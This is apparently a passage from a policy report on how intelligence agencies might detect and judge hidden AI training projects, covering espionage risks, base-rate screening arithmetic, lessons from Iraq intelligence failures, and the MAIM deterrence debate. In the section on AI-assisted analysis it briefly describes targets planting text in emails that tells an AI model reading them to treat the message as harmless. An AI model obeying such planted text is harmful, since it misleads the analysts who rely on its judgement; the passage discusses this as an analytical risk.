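If an operation is discovered, the target may move its files, replace its machines and become more careful, and the software's maker may repair the flaw that the agency used. Stuxnet spread well beyond Natanz, and outside researchers found it in 2010 and published their analysis. A human source faces worse, since Mulligan expects imprisonment at best for an agent who is caught. A source in a group of eight is also easier to identify because there are so few people to suspect.

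Intrusions can also start a conflict that neither government wanted. A government that finds another country's software on its AI laboratory's computers can't easily tell whether the intruder meant to read files or destroy them, because the same access often permits both. It may assume sabotage and retaliate, or move the project to a military site.

Officials don't always know what risks their own spies are taking. Leiden University (2024) quotes the law professor Wim Voermans as saying that the Stuxnet mission could have put the Netherlands "in direct conflict with Iran". The Dutch services had not informed the parliamentary committee that oversees them. Israel, by contrast, considered the possibility of war when it planned its 2007 strike. According to Makovsky, it avoided claiming credit so that Syria's president could deny what had happened and wouldn't feel forced to respond. Israel's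 leaders had months to consider this, while an agency that discovers a training run with two weeks left might have days.

The danger most particular to AI is that the agency may copy what it wants to stop. A new training method may be a few pages of notes and code that any reader can use, whereas stolen photographs of a reactor don't give anyone plutonium. The agency's government might decide that the method is too valuable to ignore, or pass it to a national AI company. Perrigo's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes a report in which Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government, found that no leading AI company could keep its models from a determined state. OpenAI replied that the claims about its security seemed outdated. If Gladstone AI is right, a method stolen from five people could reach several governments within a few years.

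Intelligence agencies lose secrets too. In 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools stolen from the NSA, and within weeks other hackers used one of them in WannaCry, an attack that disrupted British hospitals.

An agency can lower this risk by copying as little as possible. Analysts may be able to tell from usage logs alone whether a project exceeded a computing limit, without copying any code. But the draft agreement also restricts research into more efficient methods, and nobody can judge whether a method is restricted without learning roughly how it works. The agency could limit the material to a handful of analysts and destroy it afterwards, but other governments would have to trust that it had done so.

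### Whether anything else would work

The case for accepting these risks is that covert access may be the only method left against a project behind an air gap. However, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) argues that whistleblower programmes and a documented chain of custody for chips could work even if developers split their work among fairly small clusters. Scher and Thiergart think governments could also have financial intelligence ready within a year. These methods carry much less risk of a diplomatic crisis, so an agency should try them first. But they are weaker against small projects, which have fewer members and spend less.

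These alternatives are also better at revealing that a project exists than at showing what it has built. A whistleblower could do both, but only if one comes forward. Under a treaty, inspectors could visit the site openly once an agency had located it. The case for covert access is therefore strongest when a government refuses inspections and no insider is willing to talk. Even then, the agency needs strong grounds for suspicion before it attempts an intrusion, because if the attempt fails, it may not get a second chance.

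### The four projects

The start-up is the easiest to hack, since its members use ordinary laptops and take no special care. Hacking may also be the simplest route legally, even though it is more intrusive than asking an American company for the group's email. That request requires a Section 702 certification that may not cover the group, while entering a member's laptop abroad under Executive Order 12333 requires neither a certification nor a judge's approval. If the group's rented chips are in the United States, FISA would probably apply to breaking into them.

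A foreign agency would read the Chinese group's files mainly by hacking either the members' laptops or the cloud company. The company holds more data but also serves thousands of other customers, and Beijing would take an intrusion there more seriously. Large Chinese computing centres may not be especially secure. cogdef mentions a hacker who claims to have taken more than 10 petabytes from the National Supercomputing Center in Tianjin, equivalent to over 3,000 models the size of Kimi K3.

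American law doesn't allow American intelligence agencies to hack the five Americans. If investigators had evidence of a crime and knew the address, they would do better to enter the unit with an ordinary warrant and take the servers. If the group had encrypted its disks, investigators would need to find the machines switched on or get the passwords. A foreign agency wouldn't be bound by American law, but it would have to find the group first and then risk a crisis with Washington over five private citizens.

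The state laboratory has a real air gap, but its staff carry disks across it, as the targets of the tools in ESET's survey carried USB drives. The laboratory would know this history and could allow only a few inspected disks in each direction. An agency might still get into the outside computer where staff prepare those disks. The agency would then see which data, software and models went into the laboratory, but it might never see a training log, since a careful laboratory has no reason to send one out.

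## Judging whether the evidence shows a hidden AI project

Suppose 100,000 groups do machine learning and ten of them are hidden projects. An agency screens them all with a test that catches 90% of hidden projects and wrongly flags 1% of innocent groups. The test finds nine of the ten projects, but it also flags about 1,000 innocent groups, so a flagged group has less than a 1% chance of being a hidden project.

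The agency could then apply a second, equally accurate test to every group on the list. If the two tests' errors are independent, about eight hidden projects and ten innocent groups will remain. But if a shared flaw makes the second test flag half of the false alarms again, about 500 innocent groups will remain along with the eight projects.

| Tests applied | Hidden projects left | Innocent groups left | Chance that a remaining group is a hidden project |
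|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 99,990 | 0.01% |
| One | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| Two, with a shared flaw | 8 | 500 | 1.6% |
| Two, independent | 8 | 10 | 45% |
| Three, independent | 7 | 0.1 | 99% |

A hidden project is 90 times as likely as an innocent group to trigger the test, so each independent positive result multiplies the odds that a group is a hidden project by 90. Without a lead, those odds start at about 1 to 10,000, and one positive result raises them only to about 1 to 111. If the agency starts with a tip from an informant who is right one time in ten, the odds start at 1 to 9, and the same result raises them to 10 to 1.

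Collection without a lead therefore produces mostly false alarms that analysts must investigate. If two analysts spent a month on each of the 1,009 flagged groups, it would take 168 analyst-years to find nine projects. The agency also can't tell from the number of alarms whether any hidden projects exist. With none, it would still get about 1,000 alarms, and chance alone would move that figure by about 30 in either direction.

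Real tests would probably be worse than this one, and an agency would struggle to measure how much worse without known hidden projects to try them on. Different tests would also tend to be wrong in the same cases. A flat electricity load, a month's rental of 64 chips and the download of a very large model are all good evidence of serious AI work, but a legitimate AI company might produce all three. To find *hidden* projects, the agency also needs evidence of concealment, such as a false name on an account or chips bought through a shell company. Evidence of concealment can have innocent explanations too, but they differ from the innocent explanations for evidence of AI work.

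### Testing an intercepted message

In 2004 a British inquiry led by Lord Butler examined how accurate intelligence on weapons of mass destruction had proved. Its method for testing a report applies just as well to AI. Analysts should check where the report came from, work out what it means, and then compare it with everything else they know.

An intercept usually passes the first check more easily than an informant's story because the agency has the original words. With an informant, the agency has to ask whether each person in the chain quoted the last one correctly, whether the informant could have known the facts, and whether money or a wish to please shaped the account. But the writer of an intercepted message may still have been wrong or boasting. For example, a member of a start-up who tells an investor that its model will soon beat the best in the world may be exaggerating to raise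 money.

Two reports that agree do not always confirm each other. In Butler's example, a source says that a factory has started work and a satellite image shows trucks outside it, but both may rest on the same observation of activity at the site. An informant and an allied agency might both report servers in the five Americans' unit because both heard it from the same electrician. But one source can sometimes be enough, since an authentic training log outweighs any number of rumours that a group isn't training anything.

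Analysts then look for rival explanations. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, some officials thought Iraq wanted aluminium tubes for centrifuges to enrich uranium. The Butler review found that the evidence pointed overwhelmingly to rockets, The Independent reported. Most traces of a small AI project can also be explained in more than one way.

| Evidence | Innocent explanation | What could settle it |
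|---|---|---|
| A flat load of 100 kilowatts | Cold storage or cryptocurrency mining | Delivery records, or a description from someone who has been inside |
| 64 rented chips busy for a month | Commercial training or scientific simulation | The stored code |
| Several researchers stop publishing together | A new company with trade secrets | Investors, job advertisements, a product |
| Download of a very large open model | Private use by a firm's staff | Logs showing whether the group retrained it |

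Judging between these explanations requires an expert who knows the relevant technology. During the Second World War, Britain's leading rocket specialist said that an object on a German test stand could not be a rocket. The specialist knew only solid-fuel rockets, which would have been impractical at that size, and the object was the liquid-fuelled V-2. A specialist in large language models might similarly fail to recognise code for a different kind of AI.

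An agency is easiest to deceive when it has few independent sources, as it normally will with a small project. Before D-Day, the Allies fed Germany false information through several channels at once, so that the channels seemed to confirm one another. A small group can't do that, but it can write emails about a medical-imaging product that doesn't exist. Analysts should give more weight to evidence that is hard to fake, such as electricity use or a shipment of chips. They should also be suspicious if a group discusses its harmless work openly and encrypts everything else, although many companies do that for ordinary reasons.

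Some questions will remain open however much intelligence is collected. The Butler inquiry distinguished secrets, which somebody knows and a spy could learn, from mysteries, such as how a leader would react to events that have not happened. The number of FLOPs a project has used is a secret, but what its members would do with a much more capable model may be a mystery, because they may not know themselves.

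### How agencies first underestimated Iraq and then overestimated it

Before the 1991 Gulf War, Western agencies knew that Iraq had nuclear ambitions but badly underestimated its programme. In September 1990 Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee, which assesses intelligence for ministers, thought Iraq needed at least three years to be able to make bomb material and another year to make enough for one device. The committee assumed that Iraq was using only centrifuges. After the war it learned that Iraq had investigated four ways to enrich uranium and had got furthest with one that uses electromagnets. In October 1991 it concluded that Iraq could have had its first weapon by 1993 if the war had not interrupted the work.

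Davis and Kay estimate in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* (1992) that Iraq's programme employed 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers and cost $5 billion to $10 billion. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the target list on the eve of the bombing included two nuclear sites, and inspectors later uncovered more than twenty.

The committee saw no reason to doubt a reassuring inspection in November 1990 and concluded that Iraq had not diverted its declared reactor fuel. But checking declared fuel could not reveal undeclared factories. Allison and Herzog describe how the discovery led to new rules that give nuclear inspectors wider access in countries that accept the rules.

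Agencies that overlooked most of an effort by 27,000 people in Iraq could certainly overlook an eight-person start-up. The comparison isn't quite fair, because Iraq had a police state to protect its secrets and the start-up doesn't. The mistake about centrifuges is a more useful warning, because a search designed around clusters of H100s that train language models could miss a group working on the brain-like AI that Byrnes expects.

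Analysts then erred in the other direction. Butler found that past underestimates of Iraq had influenced later assessments more than past overestimates had. For instance, the committee estimated Iraq's chemical weapons at 6,000 to 10,000 tonnes by multiplying the factories' supposed full capacity, 3,000 to 5,000 tonnes a year, by two years. Iraq later declared that it had made 3,859 tonnes in the programme's whole history, though UN inspectors could not fully verify this. The committee explained its assumption at first but left it out of later papers. Readers who saw only the estimated range could easily conclude that Iraq was hiding the difference.

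The same thing could happen with computing. The start-up's monthly bill implies at most 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP, which is above the draft agreement's limit on post-training, but a more realistic estimate of 6.6 × 10²² FLOP is below it. An analyst who reports the first figure without the words "at most" would make a legal project look like a violation.

By 2002, Britain's foreign intelligence service, MI6, had five main sources on Iraq's weapons, who generally lacked first-hand knowledge. After the war, only two of the five still seemed fully reliable, and their reports had been the least alarming. A study published by the CIA quotes the finding of Lord Butler's postwar inquiry that officials had placed more weight on some reports "than they could reasonably bear". Butler blamed long chains of informants, agents being asked about matters outside their field, and a shortage of sources that led officials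 to trust untried ones. MI6 had also weakened its checks after budget cuts in the 1990s.

False reports seemed to confirm each other. An Iraqi refugee codenamed Curveball described mobile factories for biological weapons, and the committee treated the reports cautiously until other human sources appeared to support them. MI6 later withdrew one of the supporting reports, an influential one from September 2002, because its supposed source denied having provided the information. The BBC's *Chilcot report* says that a later British inquiry, under John Chilcot, recorded concerns that one MI6 source had coached another. Butler attributed the errors in the Curveball reporting to misunderstandings, whereas the BBC calls the case a deception.

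MI6 had kept the September report from the defence ministry's weapons experts to protect its source. If an agency shows a stolen AI method to only a few analysts, some of them need to be experts who can tell whether the method works.

### The surprise at DeepSeek

The release of DeepSeek's R1 model in January 2025 surprised senior officials from the Biden and Trump administrations, according to The Cipher Brief's *Lessons for U.S. Intelligence from the 'DeepSeek Surprise'*. The Washington Times (2025) reports that OpenAI had told senior officials it thought it was four to six months ahead of its competitors.

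DeepSeek had not been hiding. Chinese media had published detailed profiles of it since 2023, including the size of its offices, and SemiAnalysis had written about it several times. Some Pentagon employees were reportedly using its chatbot by autumn 2024. Yet in From the New World's *How DC Missed DeepSeek*, a commentator recalls never hearing the company mentioned in Washington that year, and estimates that common knowledge among researchers and companies takes about two years to reach the city.

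It is hard to say whether this was an intelligence failure. The agencies' earlier reports are classified and may have contained warnings that officials didn't read or remember. The Cipher Brief infers from the officials' surprise that the agencies gave no real warning, which is plausible but unproven.

Officials could have learned a lot about DeepSeek without intercepting anything. For a small project that publishes papers or advertises jobs, a few analysts who read Chinese and understand AI might be more useful than another cable tap. They would help less against the five Americans, who publish nothing.

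### What AI models add to the analysis

An analyst who spends a minute on each message would need about ten years of working time to read a million messages. An AI model can read them in hours, translate them, and pick out the few that mention a training run. It can also summarise what stolen code does. Allison and Herzog report that intelligence agencies already use pattern-recognition software to look for illicit nuclear purchases in trade, financial and shipping records. The same approach could link a chip purchase in one country to a shell company in another.

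But reading more messages doesn't change how rare hidden projects are. A model that wrongly flags one innocent message in a thousand produces 1,000 false alarms from that million. People still have to check them, and they may rely on the model's summary when the original is long or in another language. A summary can leave out the "may" and "at most" that made the original accurate, much as the committee's later papers left out their assumptions.

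AI can also create the shared flaw from the invented example. If one model analyzes a group's emails, invoices and code, it may misinterpret all three in the same way, and the agency will seem to have three sources that agree. A second model helps less if both were trained on similar data. A better safeguard is to have an analyst judge one of the sources without seeing the model's conclusion about the others.

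A target who expects an AI model to read an email can also include text that tells the model to treat the email as harmless. Messages are becoming weaker evidence because a model can write months of believable correspondence for an imaginary company in an afternoon. The Modern War Institute, at the US military academy at West Point, expects fake images, false sensor signals and poisoned data to become common in the contest between those who hide and those who search. It mainly discusses nuclear forces, but a small AI group would find fake text much easier to produce than fake military equipment.

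AI could reduce the danger that an agency copies a method it meant to stop. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) suggests that AI inspectors could examine code on site and report only whether it complies with the rules. An agency could likewise have a model examine code it has stolen and return only a verdict. But officials would have to trust a verdict they couldn't check, which is uncomfortable if they mean to act on it.

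### Whether states can see enough to deter each other

Hendrycks and colleagues would have states act on such evidence much more drastically. They argue that no great power will let a rival gain sole control of superintelligence, for fear that the rival would use it to dominate others or would lose control of it and cause a disaster. States will therefore threaten to sabotage a rival's dangerous projects, a situation they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. States could start with espionage and escalate to covert sabotage, then open cyberattacks, and finally missile strikes on data centres.

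The threat works only if states can tell which projects are dangerous. Hendrycks and colleagues are optimistic that they can, and write that one unknown flaw in Slack or the iPhone would be enough to spy on most companies' AI work.

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) is much less optimistic. Chips and data centres are easy to count but may be poor measures of progress, because a better algorithm can matter as much as hardware. The article's main example is DeepSeek's R1. A breakthrough could also come faster than spies can report it, and the work may be spread over many laboratories and sites. The United States might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for a race to superintelligence, and attack. It might also miss a powerful new design. The article adds that spying on a rival's progress looks much like stealing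 it, which could raise tensions.

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) questions Hendrycks's proposal to treat fully automated AI research as a line that no state may cross. MIRI argues that this line comes very late and that a state could approach it in steps too small to justify an attack. It also finds the argument for inspections circular, because states are supposed to win access by threatening sabotage but can't make a precise threat until they can see what the rival is doing. MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at making advanced chips or gathering them in large numbers, which outsiders can observe more easily.

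Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, answer that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without their framework. States would spy on each other and prepare sabotage anyway, so they would do better to agree on warnings and inspections. Hendrycks and Khoja expect automated research to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which leaves time to respond. They also argue that a threat can deter without an exact threshold, since no country has tested how large a cyberattack on the American power grid would provoke a war.

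They are right that their critics partly object to the race itself. But that reply doesn't improve the evidence, and announcing that it will attack on suspicion gives a state more reason to worry about false alarms. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, puts the chance that the whole mechanism works at about 25%, the product of a 70% chance that China expects American superintelligence to leave it powerless, a 60% chance that it then acts, and a 60% chance that the United States backs down. Delaney thinks China would probably notice steady progress but could miss a sudden jump from a new algorithm.

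Most of this debate concerns huge projects. Hendrycks and Khoja rely on the fact that frontier AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware in data centres too large and hot to hide, which isn't true of a project with 64 chips. Their main fear, automated research, is also beyond a small project for now. Hendrycks and colleagues illustrate it with 10,000 copies of an AI, each working about 100 times as fast as a person. Sixty-four H100s can hold one copy of a model the size of Kimi K3. That copy could handle many tasks at once, but the project would still fall far short of the research capacity in their example.

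The point about algorithms does apply to small projects, since a few people with little hardware might find the next important one. MIRI's demand for a line that outsiders can monitor also applies, but it is hard for MIRI's own draft agreement to meet, because the agreement's 16-chip limit covers sites that Scher and colleagues expect to be difficult to find. Hendrycks and colleagues propose AI inspections for a "far future" in which development needs less computing or fewer large sites. That may already be true of research into new methods.

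Deterrence also requires a government that can give in to the threat. It could work against the state laboratory, whose government might decide that the project wasn't worth even a modest chance of discovery. Threatening Beijing over the Chinese group would achieve little if Beijing doesn't know the group exists. Hendrycks and colleagues deal with private groups mainly by keeping chips and powerful models away from them, but that is no longer possible once a group owns its servers and has an open-weight model.

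### Opening or dropping a case

In principle, an agency should open a case when the chance that a group is a hidden project, multiplied by the harm of missing it, exceeds the chance that the group is innocent, multiplied by the harm of investigating an innocent group. If missing a project is 100 times as harmful as investigating an innocent group, the agency should open a case when the chance of a hidden project is above about 1%. In the invented example, a group that one test has flagged falls just short, at 0.9%.

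The result depends almost entirely on how harmful a miss is assumed to be. Someone who thinks a small project could build superintelligence on its own might rate a miss as a million times as harmful. The same rule would then justify opening a case against all 100,000 groups. That conclusion is hard to accept, and acting on it wouldn't work, because an agency with 100,000 open cases could give hardly any attention to the ten that matter.

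A miss may well do less harm than that, because a hidden group that has to test its ideas at scale gives the agency a second chance to notice it. The harm could still be serious if the group removes the safeguards from a capable model and releases it, because nobody can recall the copies. Under a treaty, a missed project might also convince other governments that the rules don't work.

False suspicion can do great harm to the person suspected. In 2015 FBI agents with guns drawn arrested Xiaoxing Xi, a physicist at Temple University in Philadelphia, for allegedly sending China the design of a device called a pocket heater. The case rested on Xi's emails. Other physicists explained that the emails described a different device, and prosecutors dropped the charges four months after the arrest. The investigators had obtained genuine messages but misunderstood the science. AI researchers who write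 to colleagues in China about training methods could easily face the same risk. A researcher can lose a visa or a security clearance even if the investigation never becomes public, and may never learn why. Researchers who hear of such cases may stop working with foreigners or avoid subjects that attract attention, including research on making AI safe.

Judging by the long argument over Section 702, civil-liberties groups would probably want a named suspect before any collection, a judge's approval before anyone reads an American's messages, and published figures on how often the agency was wrong. They would almost certainly reject screening all 100,000 groups. Security officials would probably want to begin on much weaker evidence, since they often have to search to find out whether a suspicion has any basis. They would also want secrecy and speed, because a training run can be over in weeks.

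These demands conflict less if the agency proceeds in stages. When the probability that a group is hiding a project is 1%, the agency can read the group's papers and company filings, which hardly affects anyone. At around 45%, demanding billing records seems reasonable where the law allows it. Reading private messages or hacking should require a higher probability and approval from someone outside the investigation. Officials would get their early start, and most innocent groups would never have their private messages read. The civil-liberties groups would still object, with good reason, if the initial screen used private data, because nearly everyone in it is innocent.

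The agency should also decide in advance what would lead it to close a case. Otherwise it may treat a lack of evidence as proof of good concealment, as some did with Iraq. Intercepting little is weak evidence of a hidden project, since many ordinary companies encrypt their messages and keep servers on their own premises. It would help to set a review date and delete the collected data then unless something new has turned up. The agency can reopen the case if the group later rents a large cluster.

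Investigators might close the start-up's case quickly, because a group that doesn't try to hide probably describes its business on a website. American investigators would mainly want to know whether the Chinese group has state backing, and should lose interest if they find none and the work looks harmless. The investigation of the five Americans would probably never go beyond public records, unless a law required them to declare their servers and someone who had seen the servers came forward. Evidence about the state laboratory needs the most care before anyone acts on it, because the laboratory's government can plant false information and retaliate for a mistaken attack.
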